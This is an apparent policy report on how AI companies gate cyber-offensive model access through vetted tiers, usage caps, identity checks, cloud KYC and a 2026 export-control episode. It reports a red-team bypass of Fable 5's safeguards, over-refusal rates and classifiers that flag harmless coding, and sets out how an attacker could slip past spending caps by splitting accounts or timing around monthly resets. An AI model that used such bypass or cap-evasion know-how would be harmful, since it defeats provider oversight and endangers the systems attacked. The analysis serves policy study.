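Daybreak is off by default, even after an organisation is approved. An owner of the organisation has to turn on the approved tier for an API project or for chosen users in Codex. The user then has to switch Daybreak on before making a request, and a program that uses the API generally has to include a setting that names the tier. If any of these steps is missing, the model usually answers with its standard safeguards. A web developer at an approved bank can therefore use the same model as the bank's security team without getting the looser safeguards, as would a thief who stole a key from an ordinary project.

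The effect also depends on the model, as OpenAI sets out in its overview of Daybreak.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
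| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

An individual with Blue must therefore choose between GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard safeguards and GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals. Anthropic's lowest tier includes its strongest security model but permits a narrower range of work. OpenAI's approach is safer if the main danger is that a powerful model's safeguards will fail. Anthropic's is more useful to a defender whose permitted task is very difficult.

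Joining OpenAI's Daybreak programme does not change whether a customer has zero data retention. For GPT-6 Cyber, however, OpenAI requires a project with zero data retention to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing, and it accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

### What approval changes

OpenAI's August test of how often its models respond to advanced security requests is the clearest public measure of what a tier does. The full results also cover its earlier security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

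| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes so little difference here because it removes only the classifiers around Sol, and Sol is still trained to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less, partly because security researchers had complained about the earlier model. In one example, a user asked for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Sol refused with and without the classifiers, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. A security tester might use such a program to show a client what a thief could take from an employee's laptop.

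Blue may still be useful despite the 2.0% figure, which comes from a test of advanced requests. OpenAI recommends Blue for work such as malware analysis, code review and responding to break-ins, where the classifiers may have been the main obstacle. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who thinks Blue would have helped the Hugging Face staff who couldn't use leading models while they dealt with the July break-in.

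A model with a higher completion rate can still be worse at some tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at finding unknown flaws and, in ExploitGym, at turning known flaws into exploits. But Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns. OpenAI's results therefore contradict Infosecurity Magazine's report that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat OpenAI's other models at every task. A security team might use GPT-5.6-Cyber for an exploit that Sol refuses to write, then use Sol for the report.

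OpenAI designed and ran the test, and all the requests came from OpenAI, so the result can't show how many people who make real requests are honest.

Anthropic describes Fable 5.2, which it sells to the public, and Mythos 5.2, its less restricted version for vetted teams, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. It can therefore change what a tier allows without training a new model. But the public product depends heavily on its safeguards, because anyone who got around them would be using the same model as the vetted teams. Anthropic also warns approved members that Claude may still refuse work that their tier allows.

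Approved users also take on some of the safety work. OpenAI advises customers to run the agent in an isolated environment without access to live systems or the open internet, and to specify which machines it may access. It also strongly encourages them to use a mode in which an automatic reviewer checks risky actions before they run. Goller similarly argues in Infosecurity Magazine that the customer's own infrastructure has to limit what an agent can reach. Vetting does little to protect a company that then gives the agent unrestricted access to its network.

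### Results without access to the model

Anthropic serves customers it has not vetted for security work by limiting what they receive from the model. In August, it argued that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model, and that the risk is much lower if the user receives only a patch or an alert. It therefore put Mythos into Claude Security, a service that scans an enterprise customer's code. The customer chooses the code and receives a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit, and a person must approve every patch. A list of flaws can still help an attacker if the code also runs on other people's systems.

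Security companies can apply to build similar defensive products on Claude, provided customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. In October, Anthropic (2026) also launched a free scanning service for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

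Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services, but Anthropic still does the vetting. Customers of Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry prove that they administer their cloud account, usually by running a command, and then apply to Anthropic like anyone else. On one of Google's services, they must also agree to share data with Anthropic. Access to Mythos through a cloud provider starts about five business days after approval. Similarly, Amazon's customers can use Daybreak on Bedrock only after OpenAI has approved them.

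### A bug hunter and a testing firm apply

Suppose an independent bug hunter suspects a flaw in a payment app. The app's maker runs a bug bounty, so she may test it within the published rules. She applies to Anthropic for Defense Access from a Pro account, shows her passport, takes a selfie if asked, and describes her work. She can expect a decision in about two days, and if she is approved, access turns on automatically. Anthropic counts independent bounty research as internal use, so she doesn't need a second approval. She can then use Mythos 5.2, though on a Pro plan she must pay for it with extra usage credits.

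Her tier covers confirming a vulnerability, but developing exploits requires Red Team Access, which isn't open to individuals. The two are hard to separate in her job, because she may need a working exploit to get paid. Claude may help her analyse the suspicious code, then stop helping when she asks for a script that proves the vulnerability is real.

At OpenAI she can apply only for Daybreak Blue. She needs a paid plan and a hardware key before the identity check, and after approval she has to switch Daybreak on in Codex. She can then use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals. It will probably help her sort and check her findings, but it may well refuse a request for a full exploit chain. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always refused such requests with Blue access in OpenAI's test, though OpenAI may have trained the newer model differently.

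Suppose a two-year-old testing firm with six employees and no accreditation wants the agent to help it attack clients' systems under contract. Anthropic accepts such a firm for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, and has at least two testers with offensive security certifications. The firm must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months. It needs an Enterprise or Console account and may wait more than two weeks. It can use Defense Access in the meantime if it qualifies.

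Even then, approval covers only the firm's own code and systems. To work for clients, the firm must also apply for approval as a managed service. Its staff must operate the model themselves and review the finished report before the client receives it, and the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. A company officer must sign off on the arrangement. The second application takes about a week to review, and the firm needs a separate approval for each service. If it starts serving clients before it is approved, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

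The firm applies to OpenAI for Daybreak Red, which includes GPT-5.6-Cyber but not GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI lets approved staff test someone else's systems if they have explicit authorisation, so the firm appears not to need a second approval for ordinary client work. It is not allowed to give clients access to Daybreak or build it into a product for them. Its contract with OpenAI exposes it to more financial risk. If one of its testers goes beyond a client's permission and attacks a supplier's server, and the supplier makes a claim against OpenAI, the firm may have to pay, without the usual limit on its liability.

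## What do usage tiers and cloud abuse policies achieve?

Most people who use a coding agent never apply to a vetted programme. Apart from the safeguards built into the model and its classifiers, the only controls they face are a payment requirement, a usage limit and an occasional ID check. The same controls apply to an attacker with an ordinary account.

### The current tiers

Usage tiers mainly apply to the API, which developers' programs use to send requests to a model. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists three paid tiers, and an account moves up automatically once it has bought enough credit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets similar monthly caps but assigns tiers by usage history and "account standing". Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* adds that no deposit or purchase moves an account up, although linking it to a Team subscription can.

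The table's last column gives the limits for OpenAI's Astra models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest models the two companies sell to the public.

| Tier | How an account gets there | Monthly cap | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Free | Being in a permitted country | $100 | Not listed |
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought | $500 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit bought | $5,000 | 4 million |
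| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit bought | $200,000 | 40 million |
| Anthropic Evaluation | New or little used | Not listed | Below the Start limits |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and standing | $500 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and standing | $1,000 | 1.5 million in, 300,000 out |
| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and standing | $200,000 | 4 million in, 800,000 out |

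Anthropic's input limits let coding agents process more text than the stated figures. A coding agent resends the session at every step, so most of its input is text the model has already processed. Anthropic can cache that text, and cached text doesn't count towards the limit. If 80% of an agent's input comes from the cache, it can process 2.5 million tokens a minute under a limit of 500,000.

OpenAI gives three reasons for its limits: preventing abuse, sharing capacity fairly and managing the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API with requests to overload it. Preventing this protects OpenAI's own service, and has little to do with a customer who quietly uses the service to attack someone else.

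OpenAI also warns that reaching a higher spending tier does not guarantee access to a particular model. But both companies list limits for their strongest general models in their lowest standard paid tiers, so those models are not reserved for the customers who spend the most.

These limits have grown quickly. OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit in its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute (Willison, 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*). A customer who has bought $5 of credit now has a limit of 1 million tokens a minute on a far more capable model.

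### What a spending record reveals

A payment shows that someone has money and a working payment method. If they pay by bank card, the bank has probably identified the cardholder, so the AI company benefits indirectly from the bank's KYC check. But the company doesn't see the bank's file, and the card may be stolen.

The amount a customer spends is weak evidence of intent. A ransomware seller whom Anthropic reported on in 2025 charged $400 to $1,200 for his product. One sale at the higher price would pay for OpenAI's top standard tier twice. A student learning to secure a website might never spend $100, and would rank below the ransomware seller if OpenAI treated spending as a sign of trustworthiness.

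Time is slightly better evidence, because an attacker who expects a ban can't easily wait. According to a forum post, *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, OpenAI used to require at least 7 days since an account's first payment to reach the second and third of five paid tiers, 14 for the fourth and 30 for the fifth. Its current thresholds mention only credit purchases, so a new customer can apparently buy $500 of credit and reach the top tier on the first day. Anthropic still relies on history, and describes the low starting limits for new accounts as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. But an attacker with some money and patience can build up a history of harmless programming.

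The record also belongs to an organisation, and thousands of people may use its account. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, developers can attach an identifier for the end user to each request, and since June 2026 a dashboard has shown them blocked requests by identifier. This helps an honest developer find an abusive customer, but it is much less useful when the account holder is a reseller that wants to hide its customers.

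### One exploit or a thousand runs

Whether a usage limit stops an attacker depends on how many attempts the attack needs. An attacker with a new OpenAI account might want only one exploit, for a flaw they already know about. Heelan tested similar work in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, under six sets of conditions. The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits, and GPT-5.2 succeeded under all six sets of conditions. Its hardest task took 50 million tokens and just over three hours, and cost about $50. QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent part of Chrome or Firefox, so a browser exploit would probably cost more.

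Fifty million tokens in three hours is about 280,000 a minute. The $5 tier allows 1 million a minute, so its rate limit would not slow a user working at that pace.

The price wouldn't stop him either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $1 per million tokens for cached input, $12.50 for new text written to the cache and $50 for output. If 90% of his tokens are cached, 8% are new and 2% are output, the same volume costs:

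45 × $1 + 4 × $12.50 + 1 × $50 = $145

The split is a guess, and a newer model may need fewer tokens, but the total would have to more than triple to reach the $500 monthly cap. Buying $145 of credit for the attack also takes him past the $100 threshold for the next tier, which raises his cap to $5,000.

A more expensive exploit, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. Mythos Preview wrote it in half a day for under $1,000, working from a report of a known flaw. The cost could exceed Anthropic's $500 monthly cap for the Start tier. But the cap resets at midnight UTC on the first of the month, so an attacker could start the evening before and spend up to $500 before midnight and another $500 after.

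Others cost very little. Quantro Security's *The $3 Exploit* (2026) reports a median of $2.83 and 11 minutes per working exploit of a disclosed flaw. Forkast reports that Quantro's agents exploited 2,183 of 3,029 flaws, mostly in open-source software that is easy to run in a test environment. Quantro sells security products and benefits from alarming figures, and the flaws that are cheapest to exploit may not be the most useful ones. Even if the true median were ten times higher, though, a monthly cap of $500 would cover more than a dozen exploits.

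Searching for an unknown flaw is different because most runs find nothing important. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search cost under $20,000, or less than $20 a run, and its best result was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash the machine. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

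If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a find, the chance of at least one in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. At $20 a run, the monthly caps greatly affect that chance.

| Monthly cap | Runs it pays for | Chance of a find that serious |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 25 | 2.5% |
| $1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| $5,000 | 250 | 22% |
| $200,000 | 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

The 1 in 1,000 figure comes from a single success in a thousand runs, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The search also produced several dozen other findings. An attacker satisfied with any one of those might get it from 25 or 30 runs, which would cost $500 to $600.

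A low cap can therefore obstruct someone who needs a thousand runs, but it hardly affects someone who needs one exploit for a known flaw. At OpenAI, even an attacker who needs a thousand runs can get past the low caps, because someone prepared to spend $20,000 reaches the top tier after spending the first $500. At Anthropic, spending alone doesn't raise an account's tier, so the same attacker would have to use a Start account for 40 months, build up a convincing history, or run 40 accounts for a month, much as people split up bank deposits to stay below reporting thresholds.

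Both companies also restrict how quickly an account's traffic can rise. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, an account can go from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute in about two and a half hours, so the restriction delays an attack by a few hours at most.

These calculations leave out the safety classifiers, which would block many of the requests. On Claude Fable 5.2, requests that the cyber classifiers flag usually go to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. An attacker would lose some runs and get weaker answers in others. The classifiers probably do more to stop him than the tier does. Without monitoring, the tier's spending cap would only delay him, but with monitoring it also limits what he can do before the company notices. If damage is proportional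 to spending, an attacker capped at $500 a month can do 1/400 as much damage in that time as one capped at $200,000.

Spending caps set in dollars also allow more use as models get cheaper. In an earlier Anthropic experiment on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, GPT-5 found two new flaws and wrote exploits that stole $3,694 in simulation. The API cost was $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 did. A price cut of that size would have raised the profit in the experiment to about $913 and let an attacker with a fixed cap try 25% more contracts.

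### OpenAI's organisation verification

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking some API customers for ID. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reported that an organisation needed a government-issued ID from a supported country, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the check because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies. Verification was separate from spending, so even customers in the highest usage tier needed it for certain models.

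OpenAI didn't tell IT Brew which threats the check was meant to address. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested several possible reasons, including developers in hostile countries, theft of OpenAI's intellectual property and the need to connect dangerous prompts to real people. Theft was already a concern, because Bloomberg had reported three months earlier that Microsoft researchers saw people they believed were linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Hacking may therefore have been only a minor reason for the check.

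Forrester also expected verification to help OpenAI enforce its rate limits, and this may be verification's most useful effect. A ban or a cap has little effect if the same person can open another account in five minutes. Under the 2025 rule, one ID could verify about four organisations a year. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now allows each person to verify only one account or organisation. The attacker with 40 accounts would need 40 people's documents if verification were compulsory for the model he wanted.

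But OpenAI does not require verification for every product. Its help page says that it may ask for verification before a customer uses "certain products, features, models, or programs", without listing them, and that customers who fail can keep the access they already have. Honest users whose documents are wrongly rejected therefore keep their existing access, but a rejected attacker can also keep using every model that doesn't require verification.

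Some customers also have to verify their business, which resembles a bank's due diligence more than checking a photo of a passport does. OpenAI may ask the organisation for a tax or registration number and a description of what it does, check them against official records, and screen the organisation for risk.

Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the original scheme a "baby step". She told IT Brew that it verified an organisation rather than each person using its account, and that criminals could hijack a login after the check. In her view, companies also have to watch for abnormal behaviour and check the model's inputs and outputs. Her criticism still applies to ordinary API accounts, where one employee's verification may cover hundreds of unverified colleagues.

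### How cloud providers police strangers

Cloud companies faced a similar problem long before coding agents existed. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers that customers can use to host an online shop, train a model or attack a hospital's network. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that US cloud providers were not required to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing. The providers have relied mainly on rules about conduct, limits on new accounts and the power to cut off customers' access.

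An acceptable-use policy is the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do. The large providers' policies forbid illegal activity, spam, and breaking into or disrupting other people's systems. The policy gives the provider a contractual right to suspend violators without waiting for a court, but it doesn't prevent the violations.

Quotas limit the damage in the meantime. New accounts can usually rent only a modest number of processors, and often none of the most powerful AI chips, until the provider approves a request for more. Providers often set these limits to prevent fraud, since someone with a stolen card could otherwise rent hundreds of machines to mine cryptocurrency and disappear before the bill arrived. Quotas work well against that crime because the profit depends on volume. Like usage tiers, they work badly against abuse that needs little volume, such as renting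 a single cheap server to send commands to computers the attacker has already broken into.

Cloud abuse policies need an exception for penetration testing, because a customer who attacks her own server looks like any other attacker. The large providers now generally let customers test their own rented systems without asking first. They still forbid attacks on other customers or on the provider's shared equipment, and restrict tests that flood a network with traffic. Cloud providers have an advantage over AI companies here because they know which account rents each of their machines, so they can check whether the tester and the target belong to the same customer.

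Victims also help the provider identify abuse. When someone uses a rented machine to attack them, victims can find the machine's internet address in their logs and use public records to look up the company that controls that address. They can then send the provider an abuse report, and the provider can trace the machine to an account and warn the customer or suspend the service. A warning is often the right first step because someone else may have taken over the customer's machine.

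Victims of misused coding agents mostly can't report the abuse to the AI company responsible for the model. The model runs on the company's servers, but the commands run on the user's computer or a rented one, so the victim sees that machine's address, not the AI company's. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't tell whose model had broken into its servers in July 2026, so it could not have sent an abuse report to the right company. AI companies therefore have to find most misuse in their own records.

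Those records show more about what customers are doing than a cloud provider's do. Egan and Heim point out that cloud providers often promise privacy, and that some sell "confidential compute", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Providers can tell how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but may not know what the chips are used for. An AI company that stores prompts can read the instruction to steal a database. If it copied the cloud's quotas and suspension rules without also monitoring prompts, it would give up this advantage.

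### The US plan to identify foreign cloud customers

The US government has been trying to add an identity check to cloud services since 2021. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January that year. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an early request for comments, says the order told the department to write rules that would deter foreign hackers from using American "infrastructure as a service", which is rented processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. A foreign hacker who rents a server in Virginia can make an attack look domestic, and may be gone before investigators learn who paid for the server.

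President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110, added a second aim in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) then proposed a rule to carry out both orders. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, also runs export controls, but the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) notes that the rule would be separate from the export regulations.

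Providers would have two main duties, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). They would need a customer identification programme to identify foreign customers and report on them to the department, and they would have to report transactions in which a foreign person might train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The National Law Review adds that the identification duty would extend to foreign companies that resell American cloud services, and that the department could prohibit or restrict access to those services. Without the duty on resellers, a hacker could avoid the check by renting the same server through one of them.

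The rule concerns foreign customers, but a provider can't know who is foreign without checking, so in practice it would have to collect some evidence from Americans too. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public what minimum standard of verification it should require. That standard largely determines the cost. Checking billing addresses would be cheap but easy to get around, while checking passports would affect millions of small customers who only want to host a website.

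The i2Coalition (2024), which represents hosting and other internet infrastructure companies, wrote that the proposal had "a number of fatal flaws". It expected the proposal to harm a wide range of companies, people who value the privacy and security of their data, and eventually US national security. Hosting companies had an interest in opposing the checks because they would have had to pay for them. But their point about privacy has some merit, because hackers could steal the identity documents that providers collect.

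Comments on the proposed rule closed in April 2024. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, one of the two orders the rule was based on. That March, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed, more than four years after the first order.

Even a final rule would probably have done little about ordinary users of coding agents, because a person who sends prompts to Claude or GPT is not renting a machine to run software of their choice. The rule might have helped investigators later, if that person rented an American server to launch an attack the agent had written.

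### Why a compute threshold misses the users of finished agents

Egan and Heim proposed a narrower scheme in 2023. They wanted the US government to require KYC only for customers who rent enough computing power, or compute, to train the most advanced models. They measured compute by the total number of arithmetic operations, which a provider can work out from its own billing records:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of use

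For example, 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ in 30 days. The provider can calculate this without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computation used to train models such as GPT-4. That would have covered only a handful of projects at the time, and governments could adjust it as training methods improved.

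A customer approaching the threshold would have to identify itself, its directors and its beneficial owners, and explain roughly what the compute was for. The provider would check the answers against official registers and watch for use that didn't match them. It would report high-risk customers to the government, and refuse those that the government had barred. One argument for controlling rented compute is that the provider can switch it off at any time, whereas a country that has exported a chip can't take it back. (Export rules on remote access come from the same concern.)

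The high threshold keeps the scheme cheap. Financial institutions in the US spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, partly because they have to check almost everyone. Egan and Heim's scheme would apply to a few large providers and to customers that could afford tens of millions of dollars for training. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to catch customers who split a large project among several providers, but warned that US antitrust law might restrict such cooperation between competitors.

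Banking history also gives a reason to doubt that a legal duty is enough without enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Both reporting and customers' efforts to avoid it rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

The scheme can't catch someone who uses an already trained agent, because using a model takes far less compute than training it. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. Heelan's most difficult exploit cost about $50, a millionth of that, and even the $20,000 search of OpenBSD cost only 1/2,500 of the training figure. Prices are only a rough measure of compute, but the gap is too large for any reasonable correction to close. A threshold low enough to catch the exploit would also catch a large share of ordinary programmers,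 and the scheme would lose its main advantage.

Even with a lower threshold, the cloud provider's customer would be the AI company rather than the person using the coding agent. When someone asks Claude to write an exploit, the provider supplies computing power to Anthropic, a well-known company that would pass any KYC check. The provider has no account for the person who typed the request. Egan and Heim propose that providers look into firms that sublet compute where relevant, but Claude's customers don't rent compute, so they have none to sublet. Only the AI company, or a reseller between it and the user, can ask who the user is.

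Egan and Heim acknowledged this limit. They confined their proposal to model development and left large-scale use for later work, though they thought overseeing such use might become a policy tool. They also recognized that some existing models already made targeted hacking easier without needing massive compute, and wanted other safeguards for those models. Through the scheme, a government could learn who is training the next powerful coding agent months before anyone can use it.

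## What happened when access was treated as an export?

The US plan to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers never got past the proposal stage under President Biden. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls, a much older power, directly against an AI company. In an order that lasted 18 days, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone.

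### How export controls sort customers

Export controls limit what companies may send abroad, and to whom. In the US, the Export Administration Regulations cover "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these regulations.

An exporter first looks up the item on a control list, where each entry has a classification number. It then checks the destination, because BIS applies different rules to different groups of countries. Group D:5, for example, contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The exporter must also consider the end user and end use. It compares the buyer with government lists of barred parties, which is called restricted-party screening, and it may need a licence if it knows the product will help a weapons programme or a foreign military's intelligence service.

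Ownership matters because a barred company can buy through a subsidiary that isn't on any list. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Two months later, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2025) put that change on hold for a year. The lists also need constant updating, but S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

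Under US law, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a company in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to China. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign, wherever they were born.

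BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company without publishing a rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The letters take effect immediately and usually stay private.

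### The rule on hacking tools

The closest precedent for controlling a coding agent is the US rule on cyber-intrusion tools, which took eight years to write. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to cover systems that deliver and command "intrusion software", along with the technology for developing it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule in 2015 and received almost 300 comments. According to the bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many warned that the rule covered far too much, would require licences for ordinary defensive work, and could cripple security research. Researchers in different countries often need to send each other a working exploit to get a flaw fixed.

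The US government dropped the draft and renegotiated the international text. The 2017 version exempts technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a break-in. BIS then included a broad exemption in its 2021 rule, License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send these tools to most of the world without a licence. The table applies *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, from the Export Administration Regulations, to some typical recipients of an intrusion tool.

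| Recipient | Does ACE allow the export without a licence? |
|---|---|
| A security firm in France | Yes |
| A privately owned bank in China | Yes, because banks, insurers and hospitals get favourable treatment |
| A private security firm in China | Only for disclosing a vulnerability or responding to a break-in |
| A Chinese engineer at a private company in California | Yes, unless she is acting for a government |
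| A government agency in China | No |
| Anyone in Iran or North Korea | No |
| Anyone the exporter has reason to know will use it without the system owner's permission | No |

If the answer is no, the exporter must apply for a licence or find another exception. ACE also makes small allowances for government bodies in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, such as police investigating a break-in at a bank. BIS narrowed these allowances in 2022, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception for “Cybersecurity Items”* (2022).

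This approach keeps the number of licences down. In the older product categories that the rule affected, BIS counted 980 shipments in 2020, worth $39 million. Only 120 of them, worth $1.9 million, would have needed a licence because of their destination. BIS had no such data for the new categories.

ACE's last condition, about permission, is the same authorisation test that Anthropic and OpenAI apply to security testers, and it is probably just as hard to check. But unlike the June 2026 order, ACE distinguishes a hospital from a spy agency.

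### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a few Project Glasswing partners. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

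Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Their report reached the government. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before providing either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

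Anthropic suspended both models for all customers, not just foreign ones, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

An identity check like the one Anthropic uses for some accounts would not have solved this problem by itself. A US driving licence is a government photo ID, but it usually doesn't show citizenship, and a foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder is a permanent resident of the US. Business customers were even harder to check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for every internal tool, sales platform and automated workflow that sent requests to the models, because a foreign employee or contractor might be using the models indirectly.

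By Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, which Lutnick sent on 26 June. It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained under the original order.

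On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 at first returned only for a set of US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

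### Two accounts of the same bypass

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix it. Part of the government's account comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

| Question | Government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| What could the bypass do? | Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It found simple flaws that weaker models could also find |
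| Did Anthropic have a chance to act first? | Sacks said Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | The government gave only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass |
| Why restrict the models? | Lutnick feared their use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern | The letter gave no specific details of the security concern |
| Who judged the risk? | Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, said the government made its own assessment | Government testers at CAISI found the safeguards extremely strong |

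Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, described a demonstration that had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It reported that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, older models. If those tests are right, the bypass gave an attacker very little. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of revenue at stake.

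Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the settlement also inconveniences honest programmers.

Much of the government's reasoning remains private. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other public models had the same ability, what would get the order lifted, and who would decide. Lutnick has not published the evaluations or explained why he treated Anthropic differently from its competitors. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source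 report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with the company.

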